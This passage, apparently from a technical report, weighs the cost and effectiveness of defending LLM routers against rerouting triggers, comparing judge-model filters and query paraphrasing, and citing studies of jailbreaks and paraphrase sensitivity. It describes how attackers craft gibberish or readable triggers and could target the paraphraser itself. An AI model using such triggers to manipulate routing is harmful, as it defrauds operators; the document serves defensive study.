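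The operator can also ask for a label without an explanation, since a 60-token explanation from Luna adds $30 per million queries. Leaving out the conversation history can save more. OpenAI's jailbreak check reads up to ten turns, which might come to 10,000 tokens and cost $1,000 per million queries on Luna. If the router reads only the latest message, a check for triggers can also read only that message.

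### Running the filter before or alongside the model

OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent-building tools, describes two ways to run the check. The check can run in parallel with the main model, which is the default setting, or finish before the main model starts. Running them in parallel avoids some or all of the added delay, but the operator still pays for every check. The main model may also have used tokens by the time the check flags a query.

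The tokens an expensive model writes before the filter gives its verdict can use up most of what the filter saves. Suppose a trigger sends a 600-token query to Astra, the more expensive model, which writes 50 tokens per second, and the filter takes 1.5 seconds. By then Astra has read the query and written 75 tokens, at a cost of 0.78 cents. If the operator stops it and starts again on Sol, the cheaper model, the total is 1.30 cents, compared with 2.08 cents for letting Astra finish and 0.52 cents for using Sol from the start. The filter therefore achieves only half of the possible saving. With a judge that takes 7.4 seconds, the total rises to 2.48 cents, which is more than the cost of missing the attack and letting Astra finish.

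The operator must also hold back the start of the answer until the screening result arrives. Otherwise the user sees text from the strong model and then sees it disappear.

It may be better to run the filter alongside the router and wait for both before starting either answering model. This hides some of the filter's delay without wasting strong-model tokens, and a slower router hides more of it. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) timed the four RouteLLM routers on their own hardware. The BERT classifier took 0.04 seconds, the LLM grader 0.21, matrix factorisation 1.66 and similarity-weighted ranking 8.00. A filter that takes 1.5 seconds would finish before either of the slower two routers, but would add more than a second to the faster two.

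### The objections and the choice of judge

Shafran and colleagues considered the oracle-LLM filter unlikely to be practical. It requires an extra model call for every query, which takes a lot of computing power if the operator runs a good open model and a lot of money if the operator uses a good commercial one. They also argued that attackers can produce triggers that look natural to language models acting as judges. They did not build the filter or measure either problem, so they reported no detection rate, false-positive rate or cost.

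The cost objection still holds for a judge as capable as Astra, but based on the break-even calculation, it is much weaker for one as cheap as Luna. Whether the filter is practical therefore depends largely on whether a cheap model can screen queries well enough.

OpenAI's results for its jailbreak check suggest that it might not be. OpenAI tested four of its 2025 models as the judge on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. The ROC AUC in the table is the probability that the judge gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless conversation, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

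| Judge | ROC AUC | Attacks caught when 1% of harmless conversations are flagged | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.999 | 100% | 3.0 s |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.928 | 0% | 1.5 s |
| GPT-5 | 0.994 | 99.7% | 7.4 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.813 | 0% | 7.1 s |

Both small models did worse than their larger versions, and GPT-5 mini was hardly any faster. The zeros mean that no threshold kept false alarms to 1% while still catching attacks. These figures concern jailbreaks, which may be easier or harder to spot than triggers. The harmless conversations were also synthetic, and GPT-4.1 wrote much of their text. This could have helped the judges, especially GPT-4.1, tell them apart from attacks. Luna is newer and may be a better judge than either of the older small models.

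False alarms matter more for a router than in a sample where half the conversations are attacks. GPT-4.1 mini could catch 90% of the attacks with a precision of 0.968, which means it flagged about 3% of the harmless conversations. If a filter performed equally well on triggers and 1% of a million queries carried one, it would catch 9,000 attacks and flag about 30,000 harmless queries. More than three quarters of the queries it flagged would be harmless.

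If the operator sends every flagged query to the weak model, Sol, the bill for Astra and Sol falls by about $360, before counting the cost of screening. Only about $130 of this comes from stopping attacks. The other $230 comes from giving honest users Sol's answers to questions the router would have sent to Astra.

### Triggers in ordinary prose

A more capable judge doesn't help if the operator has it check for the wrong thing. Shafran and colleagues' filter would check whether a query is natural, which suits triggers made of unrelated word fragments. But an attacker can also write a trigger in ordinary sentences, which could pass that check.

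To test such triggers, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise what a set of hard queries had in common and write readable passages with the same features. When placed before grade-school mathematics questions, these passages had an upgrade rate of 90% on the BERT classifier, 79% on similarity-weighted ranking, 63% on matrix factorisation and 41% on the LLM grader. They raised the questions' average perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is under a language model, only from 38.6 to 44.4, while triggers found by automatic search raised it to 113.

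The researchers used the same four routers to pick the hard queries, so an attacker without access to those routers might do worse. They also didn't show the passages to a judge asked about naturalness, but a judge that assesses naturalness correctly should let a well-written passage through.

The operator could instead have the screening model check for text unrelated to the request, which might catch a paragraph about advanced mathematics in front of a simple sum. But this could also flag honest queries, since many begin with a line such as "You are an expert statistician", and pasted emails and documents are full of irrelevant text. A screening model trained to find harmful content doesn't solve the problem either, because most triggers contain none. Llama Guard, a widely used model of this kind, did about as well as guessing in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

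### How long screening takes

In measurements from 2025 and 2026, screening a query with a second language model took from a few hundredths of a second to several seconds, depending mainly on the model's size, where it runs and how much text it generates.

The fastest screening models are small and run on dedicated hardware. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a model with a few billion active parameters that screens every request and response in an application. At 5 to 50 queries per second, its median delay was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within about 60 milliseconds. It spends nearly all of that time reading the prompt because it writes almost nothing. *AgentRedBench* (2026) reports delays of 25 to 50 milliseconds for Llama Guard (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion) on a data-centre graphics processor.

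General-purpose judges are slower. In *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025), a language model that checks answers before the user sees them added a median of 0.9 to 1.2 seconds, and OpenAI's four jailbreak judges took 1.5 to 7.4 seconds. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) notes that an external screening service also adds network delay. The figures for Persona Guardrail don't include that delay.

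The price of Anthropic's fast mode implies that delay costs about 0.43 cents per second. At that rate, 25 milliseconds cost about $110 per million queries, and the 1.5 seconds that GPT-4.1 mini takes cost $6,500, most of the $7,800 that routing between Astra and Sol saves. Users who value their time at that rate therefore need one of the fast models for screening, or a router slow enough that screening queries while it runs adds no delay.

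But fast screening on dedicated hardware is cheap only when the hardware is busy. If the accelerator rents for $3 an hour, screening costs about $17 per million queries at 50 queries per second, the highest rate in the *Persona Guardrail* test. That is less than a quarter of the $75 for Luna. At 5 queries per second, the cost rises to $167. An operator with a million queries a month receives one every two or three seconds and would pay about $2,200 a month for a machine that is idle nearly all the time. That operator would do better to pay for screening by the token and accept the delay. A ready-made safety model would also need new training before it could recognise triggers.

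### Screening before an expensive run

Artificial Analysis calls a screening model "a tax on every request", but also notes that blocking a request early saves the cost of running the main system. This can save a lot when the main system is an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and may read hundreds of thousands of tokens. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends a fast check before the expensive part of a workflow. It advises developers to make the agent wait for the result when the cost or risk of starting is too high.

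Without caching discounts, a coding task that uses 500,000 input tokens and 25,000 output tokens costs $5.00 on Astra and $1.25 on Sol. If a router chooses the model once, at the start, and sends half of the tasks to each, a successful trigger costs the operator $3.75. The $75-per-million Luna screen then breaks even when one task in about 22,000 carries a trigger. Screening with Astra itself breaks even when 0.4% of tasks carry one, compared with 88% for ordinary questions, so the operator can afford a good judge for tasks like this.

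This advantage depends on screening only once per run. If the router chose a model at each of 100 equally expensive steps, and the operator screened each step at the same price, the break-even share for Luna would be 100 times higher, about 0.5%.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) shows how repeated checks add up, though its checks look for dangerous actions rather than triggers. A language model judges the critical operations that a coding agent attempts on a computer. It made an average of 7.8 judgements per task, which raised the cost by 38% and the time from 60 to 108 seconds. AgentSentinel, an earlier system, made about 64 calls per task and raised the cost by 364%. In both systems, each call added roughly 5% to the cost of the task. A single call to Llama Guard at the start added almost nothing.

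Companies already spend heavily on screening when a missed case could be dangerous. OpenAI says that in some recent launches, reasoning about safety used as much as 16% of total computing power. It found this reasoning too slow and expensive to apply to everything, so it uses smaller classifiers to choose what to examine more closely. A missed trigger on an ordinary query costs a router's operator about a cent and a half, which justifies spending far less on screening.

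### One call to route and screen

Some routers are language models, such as the RouteLLM version that grades a query's difficulty from 1 to 5. Such a router already processes the query, so in principle it could also check for tampering in the same call. This is an inference from how these routers work, not a tested result. Artificial Analysis mentions a similar way to save calls in safety screening, where one call can judge both a prompt and the response to it.

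If Luna were the router, it could screen each query in the same call. The extra 50 tokens of instruction and 5 of output would cost $7.50 per million queries, a tenth of the price of a separate screen. With Astra and Sol as the answering models, the combined call would break even if 0.11% of queries were attacks, and it would add very little delay.

The RouteLLM grader would need further training to answer the extra question, because it assigns probabilities to five grades instead of writing a reply to an instruction. The router calculates its score from those probabilities. A general-purpose model that routes by following a prompt could answer both questions, but the longer prompt might shift its difficulty scores, so the operator would have to recalibrate the threshold.

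It is also unclear how reliable the verdict would be under attack. The triggers that caused the LLM grader to misgrade difficulty might also cause it to miss tampering. An attacker with a copy of the model could search for a trigger that produces both a high difficulty grade and a clean verdict. With a separate judge, the attacker would at least have to fool two different models.

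## Rewriting every query before it is dispatched

A paraphrasing defence is meant to remove triggers without having to detect them. A language model rewrites every query, and the new version replaces the original. Shafran and colleagues discuss this as an alternative to filtering but think it is probably impractical, because it needs an extra model call for every query and the new wording may lead to worse answers.

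### How the defence works

The method is older than the attack on routers. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used it against jailbreaks in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They gave GPT-3.5 each prompt with the instruction "paraphrase the following sentences:" and limited the result to 100 tokens. *LightDefense* (2025), which uses the method for comparison, adds an instruction to return only the paraphrase. The next model would treat any other text as part of the user's request.

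To protect a router, the application sends the instruction and the query to the paraphrasing model and waits for the paraphrase. The router scores the paraphrase and compares the score with its threshold to pick a model, which then answers the paraphrase.

Shafran and colleagues reason that a model trained to produce natural text will probably leave out an unnatural string when it paraphrases a query. The model might instead copy the string with mistakes, which could be enough to disable a trigger that depends on exact tokens.

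Paraphrasing doesn't classify queries, so it has no false-positive rate. If it removes a trigger, the router sends the query where it would have gone without the trigger, as the defence test assumes. The catch rate t is then the share of triggers that stop working. But paraphrasing also changes every query from honest users, which can make the answers worse.

### What a rewrite costs

The cost of rewriting one query is

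d = (n_q + n_i)·P_in + n_r·P_out,

where n_r is the number of tokens in the rewritten query and the other symbols have the same meaning as for the filter. A filter writes a verdict of perhaps 10 tokens however long the query is. A paraphrase is about as long as the query itself, and OpenAI charges five times as much for output as for input on Luna, Sol and Astra alike. Each extra token in a query therefore adds six times as much to the cost of a rewrite as to the cost of a filter.

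The table compares a 50-token chat question with a 25,000-token document, the length Anthropic gives for a large page of documentation. Costs are per million queries, assuming a 100-token instruction, a rewrite as long as the original and a 400-token answer.

| Call | Chat question | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Luna screens the query | $20 | $2,515 |
| Luna rewrites the query | $40 | $15,010 |
| Sol rewrites the query | $800 | $300,200 |
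| Luna answers | $205 | $2,700 |
| Sol answers | $4,100 | $54,000 |
| Astra answers | $16,400 | $216,000 |

For the chat question, a rewrite on Luna costs twice as much as a screen but is still cheap. If it disables every trigger, the rewrite breaks even when 0.7% of queries are attacks, assuming an even split between Astra and Sol as the answering models and the usual 87% upgrade rate. For the 600-token query in the earlier examples, the rewrite costs $370 per million queries and breaks even at 5.5%, compared with 1.1% for the screen.

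For the document, the rewrite on Luna costs over five times as much as an answer from Luna. When the weak model also does the rewriting, the rewrite costs more than the weak model's answer if

n_q + n_i/5 > n_a,

where n_a is the length of the answer. With a 100-token instruction and a 400-token answer, this happens once the query exceeds 380 tokens. If Luna rewrites and Sol is the weak model, it never happens, because Luna charges less to read and write a token than Sol charges to read one. Even so, the rewrite on Luna breaks even for documents only if 21% of queries are attacks.

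An operator who wants more careful paraphrases might use Sol. Sol's rewrite of the document costs 30 cents and Astra's answer costs less than 22 cents, so the operator would save money by dropping the router and the defence and sending every document to Astra. With 400-token answers, rewriting a query with Sol costs more than answering it with Astra if the query is longer than about 4,000 tokens.

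Cheap models can also become expensive for very long inputs. Anthropic's example of a research paper has 125,000 tokens, which is long enough for Haiku's prices to rise fivefold. Rewriting the paper in one call would cost 37.5 cents, or 98% of what an even split between Fable and Sonnet saves on a 400-token answer. Dividing it between two calls would cost 7.5 cents.

### Waiting for the rewrite

The user waits for the whole rewrite because it can't run alongside the router, as a filter can. The delay grows with the length of the query. If the paraphrasing model writes 200 tokens per second, rewriting the chat question takes a quarter of a second and rewriting the document takes just over two minutes. If delay is priced at the rate implied by Anthropic's fast mode, a quarter of a second per query costs about $1,100 per million queries, about 27 times the cost of the tokens. The operator could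 split a document and rewrite the parts in parallel, but each call would then lack the context of the other parts.

### Lost cache discounts

Providers discount cached text only in the opening part of a prompt, called the prefix. On Astra and Sol, OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal input price for cached text if the prefix has at least 1,024 tokens. The prefix must match the cached text exactly, and Anthropic explains that a change anywhere in it forces the system to recompute everything after the change.

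Rewriting doesn't affect the application's own instructions, which come before the user's messages in the order that Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes. The operator may lose the caching discount from the first rewritten message onwards, depending on how the application stores the conversation.

If the application sends a paraphrase of the user's first message but saves the original, the history it sends on the next turn won't match what the provider cached. Paraphrasing the whole conversation again on each turn has the same effect, since the wording will probably differ each time. The operator can avoid both problems by saving each paraphrase and adding new messages after it. OpenAI likewise advises developers to append messages instead of rewriting earlier turns.

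Paraphrasing costs more when many users ask about the same document, because each new paraphrase misses the cache. Reading the 25,000-token document on Astra costs 1 cent if it is cached and 20 cents if it isn't, so losing the discount costs more than ten times as much as the rewrite on Luna. An operator who expects repeated questions could keep the discount by storing one paraphrase of the document and reusing it, which would also avoid paying for another rewrite.

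A cache miss also makes the user wait longer. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that cache hits cut the time to first token by up to 80%. Short chats without a long shared prefix are unaffected because they are below the minimum length for caching.

### Schemes that make several copies

Some defences against jailbreaks make many altered copies of each query instead of one. *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes N copies and randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, so one query needs N responses. A judge then labels each answer as jailbroken or not, and the user receives an answer that matches the majority label. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) builds on this scheme.

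*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) points out that changing characters can damage an ordinary query so much that the model no longer understands it. Paraphrasing the copies instead does less damage but adds calls. If a language model writes each of the N copies and another judges each answer, a query needs 3N calls. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) criticises such defences because the extra model uses computing power and may itself need protection.

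Answering even a few copies of each query uses up the money a router saves. If routing cuts the bill by a factor of R, answering N copies through the router costs more than answering the query once with the strong model whenever N is greater than R. For the 600-token query, an even split between Astra and Sol gives an R of 1.6, so answering just two copies costs more than using the strong model alone.

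The operator could have the router score all the copies, take a majority vote on the route and answer the query only once. Nobody seems to have tested this adaptation of the jailbreak schemes. With ten paraphrases from Luna, it would cost $3,700 per million queries, nearly half of the saving. Random character changes would use no tokens, only extra runs of the router. But Tang and colleagues had little success when they broke up triggers with spaces, so small character changes may not be enough.

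### What a rewrite removes

No published study seems to have tested paraphrasing against rerouting attacks. Shafran and colleagues discussed paraphrasing but did not measure how well it works. Zhang and colleagues compared their own detector with a perplexity filter, two safety classifiers and a vote among several routers, but did not include paraphrasing. The share of attacks that paraphrasing would stop is therefore unknown. The break-even figures above assume that a rewrite disables every trigger, so they are the lowest possible.

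The closest evidence comes from other attacks. Jain and colleagues added 20-token strings of gibberish to harmful requests, and 79% of these prompts succeeded against Vicuna, a small open model. After GPT-3.5 paraphrased the prompts, 5% succeeded, the same rate as for requests without the strings. In most cases, GPT-3.5 rewrote the request and left out the gibberish. An automatic search over tokens produced both these strings and the triggers in the first study of routers, so a paraphrase would probably remove many of the triggers.

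Paraphrasing may work less well against the readable triggers that Zhang and colleagues made with GPT-4o. These are ordinary passages of roughly 250 characters, and a faithful paraphrase should keep their meaning. The researchers found that queries with triggers lay close to truly hard queries, and well away from simple ones, in the internal representations of the router that grades difficulty. If a passage about advanced mathematics has this effect because of its subject, rewording it won't help much.

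The operator could tell the paraphrasing model to leave out anything irrelevant to the request. But the model would then have to judge what is relevant, as a filter does, and a mistake would delete context that an honest user needs.

An attacker who knows about the defence can also target the paraphrasing model. Using Llama 2 as the paraphraser, Jain and colleagues found a string that made it return a chosen 10-token adversarial text exactly. They needed access to the model's parameters and expected the attack to be much harder without it. Attacking a router may be easier, because the paraphrase only has to score above the threshold, not match a particular string. The attacker could also present the trigger as a quotation or code, which a careful paraphraser ought to copy unchanged.

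Paraphrasing can also shift the scores of legitimate queries. In one example from Jain and colleagues, "steal sensitive information" became "illegally obtain confidential data". If a router scores formal wording as more difficult, such changes will send more traffic to the strong model. With Astra and Sol, raising Astra's share by less than half a percentage point adds as much cost as attackers do when 1% of queries carry a trigger. The operator therefore has to recalibrate the threshold on paraphrased queries. Even then, a query near the threshold may go to a different model each time, depending on the paraphrase.

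### Showing the paraphrase only to the router

The operator can have the router score the paraphrase and then send the user's original text to the chosen model, since a trigger does little harm once it is past the router. This would be useless against a jailbreak, because the harmful prompt would still reach the model it targets.

Because the answering model still receives the original query, this variant avoids the damage that rewriting can do to answers and keeps the cache discount. The operator still has to pay for the extra call, which delays routing. Any text designed to make the answering model write or reason at length also still reaches it.

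The paraphrase can be much shorter when only the router reads it. The table shows the cost per million queries if Luna writes at most 100 tokens for each, under the same assumptions as before.

| Query | Full rewrite | Short version for the router | Break-even attack share, full | Break-even attack share, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | $40 | $40 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 600 tokens | $370 | $120 | 5.5% | 1.8% |
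| 25,000 tokens | $15,010 | $2,560 | 21% | 3.6% |

For the document, the short version costs almost the same as a screen and takes half a second to write instead of two minutes. Because the answering model still receives the full text, the paraphrasing model can also leave out irrelevant passages more freely, which gives it a better chance of removing a readable trigger.

Summarizing a query may remove the details that make it hard. The summary "Solve the equation below" could describe a school exercise or a research problem. If the router can no longer tell them apart, it will send some hard queries to the weak model and some easy ones to the more expensive strong model. An operator would need to measure how well the router works on summaries before relying on them.

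Because the operator has both the original query and its paraphrase, they can also run the router on each and compare the scores, which takes only one extra run. If the original scores far higher than the paraphrase, it may contain a trigger. A small gap is weak evidence, since ordinary changes in wording can also change the score.

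## What paraphrasing does to the quality of answers

Shafran and colleagues objected that paraphrasing can make answers worse because language models are sensitive to wording, but they did not measure the effect. Other researchers have measured it, mostly to find out how far benchmark scores can be trusted. Their results range from almost no change to the loss of most of a model's correct answers, largely because some studies measure the effect of one rewrite and others measure the effect of the worst of twenty.

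### Three ways a rewrite can spoil an answer

A paraphrase may lose or change something the user needs, such as a number, a name, a line of code, a quotation or the requested format. Suppose a user writes "Convert 3.5 m to feet, to two decimals" and the paraphrase reads "How many feet are there in three and a half metres?" The answering model may reply "about eleven and a half", which is true but lacks the two decimals the user asked for. Code is especially fragile, because a paraphraser that corrects a misspelt variable may remove the bug the user is asking about.

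Even a faithful paraphrase can change the answer, because models sometimes solve a problem in one wording and fail in another. To take an invented example, a model might correctly answer "Tom is older than Ann, and Ann is older than Raj. Is Tom older than Raj?" but fail on "Ann is younger than Tom, and Raj is younger than Ann. Is Tom older than Raj?" Better instructions to the paraphraser won't fix this kind of error.

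Finally, the paraphraser may answer or refuse a query instead of rewording it. In another invented example, a user asks for the capital of Australia and the paraphraser returns "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The answering model receives no question and may simply agree. If a nurse asks about a fatal dose of paracetamol, the paraphraser may return "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", and the answering model then has to respond to the refusal without seeing the nurse's question.

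### The 2023 test of paraphrasing as a defence

When Jain and colleagues tested paraphrasing against jailbreaks, they also measured how it affected answers to harmless queries. GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the wording vary from run to run. Vicuna, Guanaco and Alpaca, three early open models with 7 billion parameters each, answered the queries. The harmless queries came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and a language model judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer.

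Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. This may explain part of the drop. The 100-token limit on paraphrases may also have contributed by cutting some long instructions short, which an operator could avoid by allowing more tokens. Jain and colleagues expected larger losses on prompts that teach the model a task through worked examples.

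The benefit of paraphrasing also varied by model. On Guanaco, it cut the attack success rate from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% for harmful requests with no adversarial string. On Alpaca, it cut the rate only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an adversarial string. The drop below 95% came from GPT-3.5 refusing to paraphrase some requests. Such refusals help against jailbreaks but do little to protect a router, because an attacker trying to reroute queries usually asks harmless questions.

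Jain and colleagues concluded that paraphrasing makes the most sense when used with a detector, so that only queries flagged as suspicious might get a worse answer.

### How often the content changes

More recent paraphrasers seldom fail outright. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini paraphrase 52,966 multiple-choice questions, and it refused 31 (about 0.06%). *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an audit of 400 paraphrases written by a model that was told to preserve every number and name. The paraphrases rarely changed the meaning, but six (1.5%) stopped mid-sentence. All six were of school mathematics questions, which were the longest in the sample, and users' queries are often much longer.

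A simple program can catch some of these errors without another model call. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) compared the numbers in each paraphrase with those in the original and had Gemini 2.5 Flash redo the paraphrase until the numbers matched. The paper also instructed the model to leave mathematical formulas unchanged.

Changes in ordinary words are harder to catch. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) describes a test in which "often mistake" became "always mistake" in a passage about learning. A DeepSeek model acting as judge rejected the passage when this was the only change, but approved a broader rewrite with the same error as a faithful paraphrase. In a review of 24 such rewrites, each with one deliberate error, 20 also changed the passage's claims in some other way. That isn't an error rate for ordinary queries, but it suggests that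 an operator can't rely on a second model to check a long paraphrase. Someone who pastes in a contract and asks what it requires could get a wrong answer because of one altered word.

### Changes of wording alone

A paraphrasing defence rewrites each query once and does not select for the worst wording, so the average loss from one rewrite matters more than the gap between the best and worst prompts. The most alarming figures on sensitivity to wording measure that gap. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023.

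That loss can be small. *Say It Another Way* (2025) reports accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice academic questions, before and after two kinds of paraphrase. Gemma 3 12B, the best model in the test, fell from 56.7% to 55.5% with one kind and 54.3% with the other. Llama 3 8B fell from 46.6% to about 45%, while Gemma 3 4B gained slightly, from 32.3% to 33.0%. On BBQ, a test of social bias, none of the nine models lost more than about one point.

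Lunardi and colleagues found that paraphrasing questions often lowers models' accuracy. They took questions from six benchmarks and gave 34 models five paraphrases of each. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original wording, five did about the same and one did better. Across the benchmarks, the average model changed its answer with the wording on 15% to 30% of questions. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent.

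Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, tried many more wordings, rewriting 500 problems from each of three benchmarks about 20 times per problem. A language model discarded any rewrite that changed the correct answer. The rewrites included polite requests, reordered text and questions framed for a chef or a detective. The table gives the results, in per cent, of eight open models on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark.

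| Model | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Share of right answers that survived every rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 40 |
| Phi-4 | 93.4 | 38.2 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6 | 27.6 | 32 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 86.2 | 15.2 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6 | 18.8 | 23 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0 | 4.4 | 9 |
| Granite-34B-Code | 48.0 | 1.4 | 3 |

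In the third column, a problem counts as lost if any one of the rewrites fails, so the losses are much larger than for a single rewrite. If each of 20 rewrites independently spoiled 4.5% of a model's right answers, only 40% would stay right across all 20, which is the figure for GPT-OSS-20B. The real average loss per rewrite is probably higher than 4.5%, because failures tend to fall on the same problems, but it is far below 60%.

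Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, since rewording makes these models lose many more right answers than they gain. Much of this gap arises because a model that gets 95% of the problems right has only 5% left to gain. As a share of their right answers, the strong models lost less than the weak ones on GSM8K, although the difference on MMLU was small.

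The same study found that paraphrasing loses the fewest correct answers when the rewrite is about as long as the original query. An operator who asks for short paraphrases to save tokens may therefore get fewer correct answers.

Memorisation could make benchmark studies overstate the damage to real queries. If a model saw the test questions during training, paraphrasing them removes an advantage that the model wouldn't have had on a user's own question. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that this affects older benchmarks, though the pattern in their data is not statistically significant. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, suggests that memorisation may also explain why two 7-billion-parameter models scored lower on paraphrased science questions.

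The other is rigid scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 different sets of instructions. By the usual automatic scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 25% to 90%. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. However, the study reworded only the instructions around each question, whereas a paraphrasing defence rewords the question itself. And when human annotators checked the answers, changing the instructions still affected whether the answer was right on 27% of questions. Rigid scoring doesn't explain the results of Thakur and colleagues either, because they already used a language model as judge.

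### Newer models

The changes a paraphraser is most likely to make rarely change recent models' answers. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for 350 logic problems, each with several rewordings. When a sentence was switched to the passive voice, the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini stayed consistent in 94% to nearly 100% of cases. Harder logical rewordings reduced consistency more, especially for the small GPT-5.4-mini, which stayed consistent across all versions of a problem only 60% of the time, or 85% with high reasoning effort.

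Reasoning also helped in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026). The test described a queue of up to 1,024 people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then changed some of these to the form "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffled them. GPT-5's score with minimal reasoning fell from 94.1% to 87.1%, while GPT-5.4's score at high effort fell only from 99.9% to 99.4%. But when the longest queue was doubled to 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort scored 94% on the original wording and 65% on the altered version.

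So newer models are less sensitive to simple rewording, especially when they reason, but it can still cause errors on hard problems. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a similar pattern for factual questions, using a paraphraser trained to find wordings that cause errors. Stronger models made fewer mistakes on any single paraphrase, but some wordings still led them to wrong answers. None of these studies covers GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. A router also sends most paraphrased queries to a weak model, often with little or no reasoning, and that model may be more sensitive to rewording than the strong one.

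### When rewriting helps

The idea that rewording a question can improve the answer dates from about the same time as the paraphrasing defence. *Rephrase and Respond* (2023) proposed having a model restate and expand a question before answering it. In the two-model version, the second model sees both the original question and the restatement, so a poor restatement does limited harm.

A later approach trains the rewriter on results. *TAPR* (Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a small model for writing prompts that led to better output, as judged by a language model. The small model's rewrites raised accuracy on GSM8K and on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. A rewriter can also add information. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026), the rewriter received background material that did not contain the answer. Its rewrites raised accuracy on most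 benchmarks and rarely reduced it.

In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of rewrite matters. They broke problems into steps, recast them as a different kind of task or removed surface detail, then gave the rewritten problems to eight models. On average, the models solved 56.0% of the problems as first written. They would have solved 83.6% if someone who knew the results had picked the best version of each problem. No real system can reach that higher figure, which is partly due to having several attempts at each problem. GPT-4o mini did worse on ordinary paraphrases alone than on the original text.

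Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which new problems to rewrite and how. Without guidance, it rewrote about a fifth of them, and accuracy on those fell by 5.6 percentage points. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 15.4 points, while that of the older GPT-4o mini fell by 2.4. When GPT-4o knew which kinds of rewrite had helped with which kinds of problem, it left more than 80% of the problems unchanged, and accuracy on the ones it rewrote rose by 11.0 points.

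In one test of paraphrasing as a defence, models completed more legitimate tasks with it than without. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, hid malicious instructions in business documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase each document before another model used it. The share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 75% to 87% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 72% to 78% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 94% to 97% for Haiku itself. But every document in the test contained an attack. Llama improved because it had often refused tasks when given the original text and no longer did after paraphrasing. Nearly all queries to a router contain no attack, so paraphrasing can't improve answers to them in this way. Pai also left the user's request in its original wording.

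### Clarifying a query and removing an attack

Any query may contain a trigger, so a paraphraser used as a defence cannot safely do what a rewriter meant to clarify queries can: add what the user left out, keep the original text beside the new version, or skip queries that are already clear.

A rewriter meant to clarify queries and one meant to remove triggers also treat strange text differently. Suppose, as an invented example, that a user asks why a program printed "xK9::null_ref 7f3a". The first should keep that string, since the question depends on it, but the second might drop it because it looks like a trigger.

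Paraphrasing can also harm answers by removing specialist vocabulary. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) concludes from a test of 132,000 prompt variants that technical terms and explicit instructions keep a model's performance stable. A paraphraser that puts everything into plain language removes both. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) found similar damage in document search, which many applications run before they answer. Rewriting made the search results 9.0% worse for queries that already used the right terms and 5.1% better for poorly worded ones, so the net effect of paraphrasing every query depends on how well users write.

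### From lost quality to higher cost

An operator who wants to keep the old level of quality has to pay to recover the accuracy lost to paraphrasing. For the earlier 600-token query, routing with an even split between GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol saves $7,800 per million queries. Suppose Sol answers 85% of its share correctly and Astra would answer 95% of the same queries correctly. If paraphrasing causes about the same loss that Gemma 3 12B had on MMLU, Sol's accuracy falls to 83%.

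If somebody notices each of the newly wrong answers, the application can run those queries again on Astra. The extra cost per query is

(1 − p)·f·c_s,

where f is the accuracy that Sol loses. With p at 50%, f at 2% and c_s at 2.08 cents, this comes to $208 per million queries. That is three times what attackers cost the operator when 1% of traffic carries a trigger.

If nobody can tell which answers are wrong, the operator can lower the routing threshold so that more queries go to Astra from the start. The share of all traffic that has to move is

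(1 − p)·f / g,

where g is Astra's remaining advantage over Sol on those queries, here 95 − 83 = 12 percentage points. The operator must move 8.3% of traffic, which costs $1,300 per million queries, a sixth of the saving. Lowering the threshold costs so much more than rerunning failures because most of the queries it moves would have been fine on Sol.

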